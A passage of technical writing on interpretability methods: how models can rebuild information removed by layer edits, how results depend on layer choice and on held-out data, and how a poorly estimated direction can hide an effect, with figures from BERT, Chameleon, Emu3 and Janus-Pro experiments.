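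Models can also rebuild what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower. So even when an edit has no effect, as in *Seen but Unsaid*, the model may still depend on the property. Editing several layers at once makes it harder for the model to rebuild the property, but damages more of the hidden state.

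The result can depend on the choice of layer. In the diagram study, replacing patches at the last decoder layer changed nothing for any property, because almost no computation remained to carry image information to the answer. Removing the direction from Chameleon-7B at layer 20 instead of layer 5 also had almost no effect. Researchers who search many layers and strengths for the biggest effect need separate test data, as they do for probes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose the strength on 125 questions per task and confirmed the effect on another 125. On the new questions, the difference in damage was still 20.0 points in Emu3 and was 9.6 points in Janus-Pro.

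A search can miss an effect if it uses the wrong direction. In Chameleon-30B, the researchers first estimated the direction without passing any real images through the model, and they found no effect across 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then estimated it again from 50 photographs processed by the model's own image tokenizer. Removing this new direction from layers 12 to 23 cut accuracy on the walking questions from 57.6% to 24.0% and barely changed accuracy on the logic questions.
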